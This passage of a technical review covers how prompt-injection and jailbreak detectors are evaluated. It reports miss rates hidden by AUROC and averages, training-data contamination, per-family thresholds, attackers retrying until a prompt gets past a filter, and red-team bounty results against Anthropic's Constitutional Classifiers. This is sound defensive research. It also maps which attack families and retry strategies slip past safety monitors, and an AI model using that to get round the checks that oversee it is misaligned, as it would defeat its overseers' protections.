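| Prompt Guard 2 | Direct injections (source of the threshold) | 0.942 | 53.2% | 1.0% |
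| Prompt Guard 2 | Harmful instructions in documents | 0.894 | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Task-changing instructions in documents | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks | 0.993 | 1.0% | 16.6% |

The task-changing instructions tell a model to do something like answer in emoji or code. The judge's AUROC was only five points lower on these than on direct injections, but its miss rate was 81% instead of 31%. Its false-alarm rate also fell, so the scores of benign documents had fallen too. The judge could still separate most attacks from benign documents, but it would have needed a lower threshold to do so.

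On harmful instructions in documents, Prompt Guard 2's miss rate fell from 53% to 22%, but its AUROC fell by almost five points because it also flagged many more benign documents. The size of a drop in AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the miss rate rose or fell, or by how much.

These thresholds were not chosen to limit misses, and the miss rates were already high on the original dataset. The thresholds are also imprecise, because only about four of the 399 benign prompts scored above each one. We therefore can't tell from this study how far a filter tuned to a 5% miss-rate limit would exceed that limit on unseen datasets.

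Biswas also reports that the detectors missed attacks with near-total confidence. Confidence here is one minus the score, and its average over the missed attacks was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. For the three small classifiers, this mostly follows from their thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. Every missed attack scored below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than about 0.97.

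*Calibration error* is the average difference between a classifier's scores and the actual frequency of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, it was 0.06 across all 838 documents, but 0.91 on the 60 that contained attacks with harmful instructions. Most of the documents were benign and scored accurately, so the overall figure hid the errors on attacks. An operator who checked only that figure could conclude that low scores were trustworthy when they were badly wrong for attacks.

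Thresholds may not carry over between copies of the same classifier either. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa model, a small text classifier, five times with different random seeds. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five copies, although the copies performed about equally well at their own thresholds.

### Benchmark prompts in the training data

Researchers who train their own classifiers can easily leave a dataset out of training. With a released model, they usually don't know which prompts its developers used, so one option is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available guard models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones.

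All ten models were less accurate on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, and the largest was 57.2 points, for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The new set contained 135 attacks and ten benign prompts, so Qwen3Guard missed between 64% and 71% of the attacks, depending on how many benign prompts it classified correctly.

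Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, since many of the jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023. But the new prompts, which Young's team wrote for the study, were also a different kind of test, because more than half presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Qwen3Guard could have missed them because of this framing even if it had never seen any public prompt. The set is also small, and its stated margin of error of about 8 points is far too little to explain a 57-point gap but enough to make the 6.5-point gap uncertain.

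In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) searched PIGuard's public training data for prompts copied from BIPIA. PIGuard is a small prompt-injection detector, and BIPIA is a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in the training half, but none from the test half. It also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. The search could detect only exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

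Liu then tested PIGuard on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate AI agents that use software tools. For benign examples, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task and recorded the outputs. Liu then planted instructions in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labeled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean version.

Liu set PIGuard's threshold separately for each benchmark, to give 1% false alarms. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA's test half, 52.7% in τ-bench and 2.1% in AgentDojo. Each benchmark had its own threshold, so the drop did not come from reusing BIPIA's. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught almost three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the benign outputs.

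The copied attacks explain little of PIGuard's high score on BIPIA, since including the training half raised its detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%. But the test half still resembled the training half in form, because the same generator produced both and the attacks appeared in the same kinds of document.

A second comparison supports this explanation. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. When Liu placed InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Because nine is a small sample, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from training on the same text. It does show that removing exact copies from a test set is not enough to make it representative of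 an agent's inputs.

Biswas found that surrounding text had a similar effect. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around them, but 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding. So length was not the cause, unlike with the Gemini probes.

A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. Its training data included tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu checked the five public datasets of this kind in that data and found no attacks copied from the benchmarks. Across all fifteen detectors, the ranking on BIPIA barely predicted the ranking on AgentDojo.

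### New subjects after a careful split

Keeping variants together removes one reason test results look too good, but it does not prepare a classifier for unfamiliar text. Shire and Kim trained DistilBERT, another small text classifier, on data split this way. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, was 0.983 on the held-out split. That score and the false-alarm rate imply that it missed about 1% of attacks.

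They also had a language model write new attacks in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. At the same threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT missed less than 1% of the medical, legal and financial attacks but 56.5% of the programming ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies missed only 8.4% of the programming attacks, so it was possible to detect them.

Shire and Kim don't compare their split with a random one, so their results can't show how much separating variants lowered the test scores. Even with the variants separated, the test didn't reveal DistilBERT's weakness on programming.

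### Whether leaving out a dataset overstates the shift

A new dataset may differ from the others in its definition of an attack as well as in the attacks it contains. Biswas excluded BIPIA's instructions to do harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. Liu counted BIPIA's instructions to do unrelated harmless tasks as attacks, and no detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. Some of these misses may reflect a disagreement about labels more than a weakness in the detectors.

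An attack whose label is undisputed may still fail. When Biswas ran the harmful and task-changing instructions against two language models, only 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. But the attacks that a detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught, so the misses included attacks that worked.

Part of the fall in the combined AUROC also comes from higher scores on benign text, such as the Enron emails. The combined figure mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Each of these probes also had less training data than a deployed one would have. BIPIA supplied almost 30% of the attacks, and an operator who expected prompt injections would be unlikely to leave it out of the training data.

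These objections are good reasons not to treat 0.912, or any average miss rate over left-out datasets, as a forecast for deployment, but performance still fell. Accuracy was also lower on datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts. The average drop was 12.5 points, excluding BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are attacks. Mosscap contains no benign prompts, so changes in benign test prompts can't explain the rise in misses there.

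The method can also understate the shift. About 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, and those copies stayed in the training data when one dataset was left out. Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

Similar datasets cause the same problem for attacks. When HarmBench was left out, the probe could still learn from AdvBench, which contains similar harmful requests. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories of attack. When both datasets were left out of training, the miss rate on their requests rose from 29% to 55%, but for jailbreaks and prompt injections it rose by only about one percentage point.

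## Jailbreak detectors and the attack families an average hides

Because the overall miss rate, $M = \sum_g w_g M_g$, depends on the mix of attack families, a filter can exceed its limit even if its developers had examples of every family. Suppose a filter misses every attack from one family and 4% of all other attacks. If that family makes up a share $w$ of attacks, then

$$M = w + 0.04(1 - w) = 0.04 + 0.96w.$$

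If the attack family makes up 1% of all attacks, the overall miss rate is 4.96%, just within a 5% limit. If it makes up 20%, the miss rate is 23.2%, although the filter handles every attack exactly as before. The miss rate exceeds the limit once the family's share passes 1.04%.

Under an overall miss-rate limit $\alpha$, the miss rate for a family that makes up a share $w$ of attacks can be as high as $\alpha/w$, because all the misses may fall on that family. Under a 5% limit, a classifier can therefore miss every attack in a family that makes up 5% of attacks or less.

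Real classifiers show gaps this large. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 1% of jailbreaks and 69% of task-changing instructions. On a mixture of the two, it would meet a 5% limit only if task-changing instructions made up less than about 6% of attacks. The smaller model missed 8% of jailbreaks and 97% of task-changing instructions, so it would exceed the limit on any mixture.

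### High AUROC and almost no detection

*Beyond AUROC* compares four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. The researchers ran them on four open chat models and twelve published attack families. They added a fifth detector that uses only the text and flags passages that a language model assigns low probability. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of about 1,000 prompts from real users, then measured false alarms on 500 others.

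Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK and reported that it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 with 5% false alarms. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half benign and half malicious. It finds the $k$ nearest benign ones and averages their places in the ranking of all stored prompts by distance. If $m_j$ malicious prompts are closer than the $j$-th nearest benign one, that benign prompt is in place $j + m_j$, so the average is

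$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

A second program, trained only on benign prompts, gives a high score to prompts for which $r$ changes from layer to layer in an unusual way. The score therefore doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is.

The table shows MTK's results on two of the models for some of the families, which appear here only under their labels.

| Family | Attacks | AUROC, Llama-2 | Detected, Llama-2 | AUROC, Llama-3 | Detected, Llama-3 |
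|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 500 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | 500 | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| AutoDAN | 500 | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| DrAttack | 500 | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.960 | 86.2% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | 19 | 0.949 | 73.7% | 0.953 | 68.4% |
| PAP (Llama-2) | 37 | 0.916 | 24.3% | 0.922 | 40.5% |
| Mean of all twelve | | 0.935 | 57.0% | 0.962 | 74.2% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across twelve families, but only one of the 500 SAA prompts. The average gives every family the same weight, but real attackers use some families more than others. In a red-teaming exercise described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where people tried to make a model misbehave, one family accounted for 51% of the attack dialogues. If SAA had that share and the other eleven families split the rest equally, MTK would miss 60% of attacks on Llama-3 instead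 of 26%.

The AUROC of 0.918 is compatible with almost no detection because it is the average share of benign prompts that an attack outscores. On Llama-3, MTK's threshold flagged 3.2% of the benign test prompts, so an attack had to outscore about 97% of them to be caught. If every SAA prompt outscored about 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be about 0.92 and MTK would miss them all. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, the same AUROC and false-alarm rate would give a detection rate of about 55%. That model fails here because the SAA scores bunch together just below the threshold instead of spreading out like a bell curve.

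On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 11 more of the 500 benign prompts caught the remaining 443 attacks. When attack scores are this close together, chance variation in the benign sample can determine whether a detector catches most of a family or almost none of it. If the threshold is set for 5% false alarms on 1,000 benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 200 prompts, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

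All 500 SAA prompts contain the same harmful request, so the low detection rate might have been specific to that request. To check this, the researchers built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the SAA disguise.

Some missed families score far below the threshold. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so most benign prompts scored higher than most of the attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those attacks would block nearly all benign prompts too. But in 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, the detector caught less than 20% of some family with at least 50 attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

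### Fixing one family at the expense of others

Averages can also lead developers to discard a useful detector. The text-only detector caught 23% of attacks on Llama-3 on average, but it caught every SAA prompt, even when its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. Flagging any prompt that either this detector or MTK flagged would have caught all the SAA attacks, with false alarms on at most 4.2% of the benign test prompts. Developers could have learned this only from results for each attack family.

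Adding examples of a missed family to MTK's stored prompts had mixed effects. The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious ones with prompts of the SAA type and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The average over all twelve rose from 72% to 75%, so it would have hidden that loss. On Mistral the change made things worse all round. SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. (These figures are averages over three sets of stored prompts, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

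When the researchers randomly redrew the stored prompts and kept everything else fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. A published detection rate for one attack family may therefore depend on which prompts happened to be drawn.

### How benign traffic causes misses

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts instead of real traffic. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set the thresholds of earlier detectors they tested using 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. In *Beyond AUROC*, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model, even though its thresholds had been set this way for 5% false alarms. The table shows how many more attacks the detectors missed on Llama-2 when the researchers reset the thresholds on real users' prompts.

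| Detector | False alarms on real users, Dolly threshold | Average miss rate, Dolly threshold | False alarms on real users, reset threshold | Average miss rate, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 43.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 29.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 22.5% | 4.4% | 30.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 38.0% | 4.4% | 51.2% |
| Text-only detector | 16.2% | 65.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% |

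Both halves of the table use the same attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% only because real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly's. The probe's developers could have reported a miss rate below 5% and a false-alarm target of 5%, but no single threshold would have achieved both on real traffic.

Chance would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, even with a sample of only 200 benign prompts. MTK had fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of real users' prompts. Part of the problem was that Dolly prompts were also among MTK's stored prompts and the probe's training examples, which made new Dolly prompts look especially ordinary.

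Using real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem, because they differ between services. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four text classifiers and three monitors that read activations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Karne then reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the second collection and counted misses among 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused in one wording but answered in another. All seven monitors missed more of these requests than they had with the original thresholds. Misses rose from 162 to 270 for gpt-oss-safeguard and from 177 to 258 for WildGuard. They rose least for Llama Guard 3, from 321 to 330, but it had already missed almost all of the requests.

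### Groups by subject and by consequence

An average can also hide a higher miss rate on the requests that the protected model would answer. Karne measured this with Gemma-4-31B-IT as the protected model. Of 647 harmful requests that stated their aim plainly, the model answered 71 at least once in eight attempts. A linear probe missed 21% of all 647 but 65% of those 71. Misses on the other requests matter less, since the model refused them every time. Biswas found no such pattern among prompt injections, where missed attacks worked about as often as detected ones. Developers would therefore have to check whether their own detector misses more of the attacks that work on their model.

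Combining monitors helped little here, unlike with MTK and the text-only detector. Each pair flagged a request if either monitor did, but when limited to the same 1% false-alarm rate, no pair did better than the best single monitor on the 344 requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Detection also varies by subject. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts based on more than 150 safety policies and tested 19 guard models on them. LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful prompts about cybersecurity but only 3.4% of those based on the European Union's data protection law. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models caught 87.8% of the data protection prompts. LlamaGuard's low rate may partly reflect a different definition of harm, but an operator using it to enforce that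 law would still miss most of these prompts.

### What 19 attacks can prove

Reporting a miss rate for each family avoids these averages, but some families have too few examples for a precise estimate. In *Beyond AUROC*, one version of the PAP family contains 19 attacks, and MTK missed five of them on Llama-2. That is a miss rate of 26%, but the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 9% to 51%, so MTK may usually catch this kind of attack or may miss it half the time.

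A perfect result would not have proved much either. With no misses in 19 attacks, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/19} = 14.6\%,$$

almost three times a 5% limit. Confirming that limit takes at least 59 attacks without a miss. On Llama-2, five of the twelve families have fewer than that.

Rare families are the ones that random validation samples measure worst. In a sample of $n$ attacks, a family with share $w$ has about $nw$ examples, so the standard error of its measured miss rate is roughly

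$$\sqrt{\frac{M_g(1-M_g)}{nw}}.$$

For a family that makes up 1% of attacks, this is ten times what it would be if the whole sample came from that family. A sample of 200 attacks contains two from the family on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. To collect 59 from the family, the developers would need about 5,900 attacks.

A rare family also has little effect on the decision to approve a filter. If a sample of 200 has two attacks from a rare family, the filter can miss both and still use only two of the four misses the umbrella algorithm allows. Choosing the policy with the fewest false alarms can make this worse. If a rare family's scores are close to those of benign prompts, a policy that misses the family adds only a couple of validation misses and may avoid hundreds of false alarms.

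Developers can collect extra examples of rare attack families, as the researchers did with SAA. To estimate the overall miss rate, they then have to weight each family's miss rate by the share of attacks they expect it to make up in deployment, because the shares in their collection no longer reflect how common each family is.

### A separate limit for each group

One remedy is to apply the miss-rate limit to each group instead of to the total. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents' tool calls, such as a command to send an email or make a payment. Each field in a call has a role. A *target* field determines where something goes, a *credential* field determines whose authority the agent uses, and a *content* field holds ordinary text. An attacker may change one of these fields by hiding text in a web page or email. The filter scores each field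 and allows it if the score is low enough.

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% would allow the attacker to change about 8% of the target fields. In one experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the filter kept the overall rate at 2.9%, within its 10% limit, but let through every attacked target field. Only a much stricter overall limit could have prevented this, because the overall rate is the same whether the harmful change is in a payment account or in the text of an email.

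Rahman and colleagues instead apply the conformal risk control rule to each role separately. The guarantee still holds only on average, and it requires new fields to be exchangeable with old ones in the same role. A second version uses Clopper-Pearson upper limits and divides the violation probability $\delta$ among the groups, so its guarantee holds for all groups at once with high probability.

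The rates here are shares of all fields in a role, attacked or not, so if only 1% of fields were attacked, a detector could miss every attack and still meet a 1% limit. To limit the share of attacks missed, the developers would have to calibrate on attacked fields alone, which the paper also describes. The two rates differed little in these tests because 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked.

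For a role with $n_r$ calibration fields, the smallest limit the average version can support is $1/(n_r + 1)$. Each language model had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% limit, but only between 0 and 22 credential fields, depending on the model and the random split. The high-probability version would need about 300 credential fields for a 1% limit, and all six models together had about 91.

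Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and set one limit for the pool. This repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit would still allow the filter to miss 20% of attacked credentials. The filter missed none in the tests, but there were too few examples to guarantee that it would miss none in the future.

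Separate limits also blocked more legitimate activity. Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. They completed 27.4% with an overall limit of 10%, but only 9.9% with separate limits of 1% or 2% for the riskiest roles. That last figure rose to 25.2% when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones instead of rejecting the whole call. Some of the loss comes from the limits being stricter rather than separate. The researchers calculated these rates from recordings, so an agent that could try another approach after a rejection might do better.

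Roles are convenient groups because the filter can see a field's role and apply the right threshold. A jailbreak doesn't arrive with its family's name attached. Developers can still set a threshold for each family and then use the lowest of them for every prompt. Each family then stays within its limit, because lowering a threshold can only reduce misses. For any mix of these families,

$$M = \sum_g w_g M_g \le \alpha \sum_g w_g = \alpha.$$

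The overall limit then holds even if attackers change the mix of attack families, as long as the attacks within each family stay the same. A single threshold tuned on pooled data may exceed the limit when the mix changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that can decline to answer, reports that a single threshold exceeded the limit for at least one group in 47% of resampled trials after a moderate change in the mix.

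This protection requires many more example attacks. With a 5% limit and a total violation probability of 5% split evenly across twelve families, each family gets $0.05/12$. The minimum then rises from 59 attacks to 107 per family, or 1,284 in total. On Llama-2, half of the families in *Beyond AUROC* are too small. Extra examples from common families don't help the small ones, because each family's threshold depends only on its own examples, as in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

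The hardest family then determines how many benign prompts the filter blocks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 3.4% of Zulu attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, so a 5% miss-rate limit for that family would require a much lower threshold. If MTK can barely tell a family apart from benign prompts, operators would have to either block many benign prompts or give up the limit.

### Families with no examples

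Separate limits can't cover a family that nobody has collected, because the developers have no scores from which to set its threshold. If an unknown family makes up a share $u$ of attacks, the limits on the known ones guarantee only that

$$M \le (1-u)\alpha + u.$$

With a 5% limit, this is 5.95% when $u$ is 1% and 24% when $u$ is 20%. The miss rates of known families may help predict the miss rate of a new one, but they set no upper limit on it.

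A strict threshold can still catch new attacks. Rahman and colleagues tested their filter on attack families that were absent from calibration. The version with separate limits let through no attacked target fields, while a fixed threshold shared by all roles exceeded its 2% limit. The researchers describe this as an empirical result, not a guarantee. The separate thresholds had a large margin, since they often let through nothing even on familiar attacks. That margin is also one reason the agents completed so few tasks.

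Operators can also watch for signs of a new family. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each attack's activations with examples from every known source, where a source is one attack method used on one language model. If $S_k(x)$ measures how far a new attack $x$ is from source $k$, and $n_k$ examples from that source have distances $R_{k,1}, \dots, R_{k,n_k}$, the p-value is

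$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}.$$

A low $p_k$ means that few examples from source $k$ are as unusual as the new attack. The method averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten attacks for each source and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm if this smallest average stays above a threshold for three attacks in a row. Taking the smallest average prevents a lasting alarm when attackers switch from one known source to another, because the new attacks soon fit one of the sources well.

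This method detected 45.8% of unseen sources. An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole sequence detected 64.8%, but earlier attacks can affect its results for longer. When the researchers sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review, the combined system intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the successful jailbreaks than MTK or Prompt Guard 2 alone. The test streams consisted of attacks, with long runs from the same source. On a real service, benign prompts would appear between the attacks, and the monitor would first have to identify which prompts were attacks, including those the filter had missed.

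## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and attackers who search for misses

An attacker who can see which prompts a filter blocks will keep trying until one gets through, then use it again. The attacks a filter receives therefore depend on what it blocks and allows, and it can miss a far larger share of them than it did in testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested two generations of a filter called Constitutional Classifiers with stored prompts, live traffic and paid attackers. These tests measure misses in different ways.

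### Attacks that depend on the filter

Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks drawn at random. An attacker sends twenty different prompts, and only the last gets through. The attacker then reuses that prompt's wording for 80 more requests, which all get through. The filter has missed 81 of 100 attacks, although its developers may have measured the 5% correctly.

Each of these attacks depends on what happened to earlier ones, so they are not exchangeable. If attackers find the family that the filter misses most often and use only that one, the overall miss rate rises to that family's rate. A separate limit for each family no longer helps if attackers also search within the family for low-scoring prompts.

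*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) models this situation with an adversary who may choose each input in response to the system's earlier decisions. Methods that allow for such an adversary offer a weaker guarantee. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025), the guarantee covers the average over a sequence of inputs instead of each input. These methods also need feedback about errors, but operators rarely learn which attacks their filter missed.

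Adding successful attacks to the validation data can improve the filter, but it doesn't restore the original guarantee. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) makes the same point about examples that a learning system selects for labelling based on its earlier results.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% when attackers could revise their attempts. That figure comes from a small set of cases chosen for their vulnerability.

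### A hundred tries at a 1% miss rate

Even an attacker who learns nothing from refusals benefits from trying again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

If a classifier misses 1% of attacks, an attacker making independent tries needs 69 to have an even chance of getting at least one through, and 299 to have a 95% chance. The umbrella algorithm also needs 299 attacks to set a 1% limit with 95% confidence, because its sample must have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1% of attacks that are hardest to catch.

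Real tries are not independent. If the filter always gives the same prompt the same score, sending a blocked prompt again achieves nothing. Some requests may also be much harder to get past the filter than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance of getting through on each try and the rest have no chance. The average miss rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries an attacker with a randomly chosen request has only a 10% chance of success.

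Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution. If the chance of success per try varies between requests with parameters $a$ and $b$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries at a random request is

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)},$$

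where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 9.9$, the average per try is 1%, but the chance of at least one success is 22% after 100 tries and 37% after 1,000. With independent tries and no variation between requests, it would be 63% and almost 100%.

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful if a chatbot gave a harmful answer. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share that would succeed within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It predicts that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, although it might on a later try. Some requests may be impossible, in which case the share that succeed levels off below 100%.

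Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. Suppose exactly one prompt in a list of 100 gets through. An attacker who picks at random each time has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 tries, but one who never repeats a failed prompt is certain to find it. An attacker may learn from refusals too. If the chance per try starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every ten tries, reaching 10% for the last ten, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 99.7%. But feedback doesn't always help, as Google's researchers found with Gemini's rewritten attacks.

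Developers can't predict an attacker's success by extrapolating from a test on ordinary traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures will occur when a model receives many more queries than in testing, but the method assumes that the new queries are of the same kind as those tested.

### The first generation in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. Because making a weapon involves many steps, they were most concerned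 about *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field.

Anthropic first invited 405 red-teamers to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten harmful questions the red-teamer's strategy got the model to answer. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers submitted 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered, although nine got more than six answered. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

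The researchers then built a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. If every jailbreak that succeeded with the classifiers also succeeded without them, the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test used techniques that were absent from the training data. However, the researchers chose the thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible from their jailbreak dataset, and they don't state that they excluded the test prompts when doing so, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

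Anthropic ran this system on 5,000 conversations from live traffic to measure false alarms. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

The paper's two most impressive results therefore come from different systems. Red-teamers failed to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the system with few refusals was tested only on generated attacks, in a mix that the researchers chose.

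For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

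The earlier exercise had not ruled this out. It found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours of searching. If they turn up at a constant rate per hour, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about three per 4,720 hours, because an event expected three times has a 5% chance of never happening. At that rate, 3,700 hours of searching would produce more than two on average.

The demonstration was also easier in some ways than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

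### The successor's refusal rate in live traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a cascade that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. They tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This was a *shadow deployment*, which usually records a new system's decisions without enforcing them.

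The researchers estimated this rate in actual use by counting flags among real users' queries. If attacks made up a small share of that traffic, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, which it would reach only if every flagged query was benign.

The flag rate of 0.05% doesn't measure misses. At that rate, the system would flag 500 queries in a million. Suppose 100 of those were attacks. The miss rate would be 17% if the system let another 20 attacks through and 90% if it let 900 through, but the flag rate would be 0.05% either way.

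Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations, measured on a small sample with different classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier system, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer than that version.

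### The yield of a search

To find misses, Cunningham and colleagues relied mainly on red-teamers, whom they offered up to $35,000 for strategies that worked on eight harmful questions. They called a strategy a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew answers to more than five of the questions and graders scored those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the red-teamers sent. They excluded users who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused, because those users might have been using the free access for something else.

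Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system over about 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours, a rate of 0.00505 per thousand queries. The table compares this rate with those of the earlier designs and gives two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
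|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the 2025 system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
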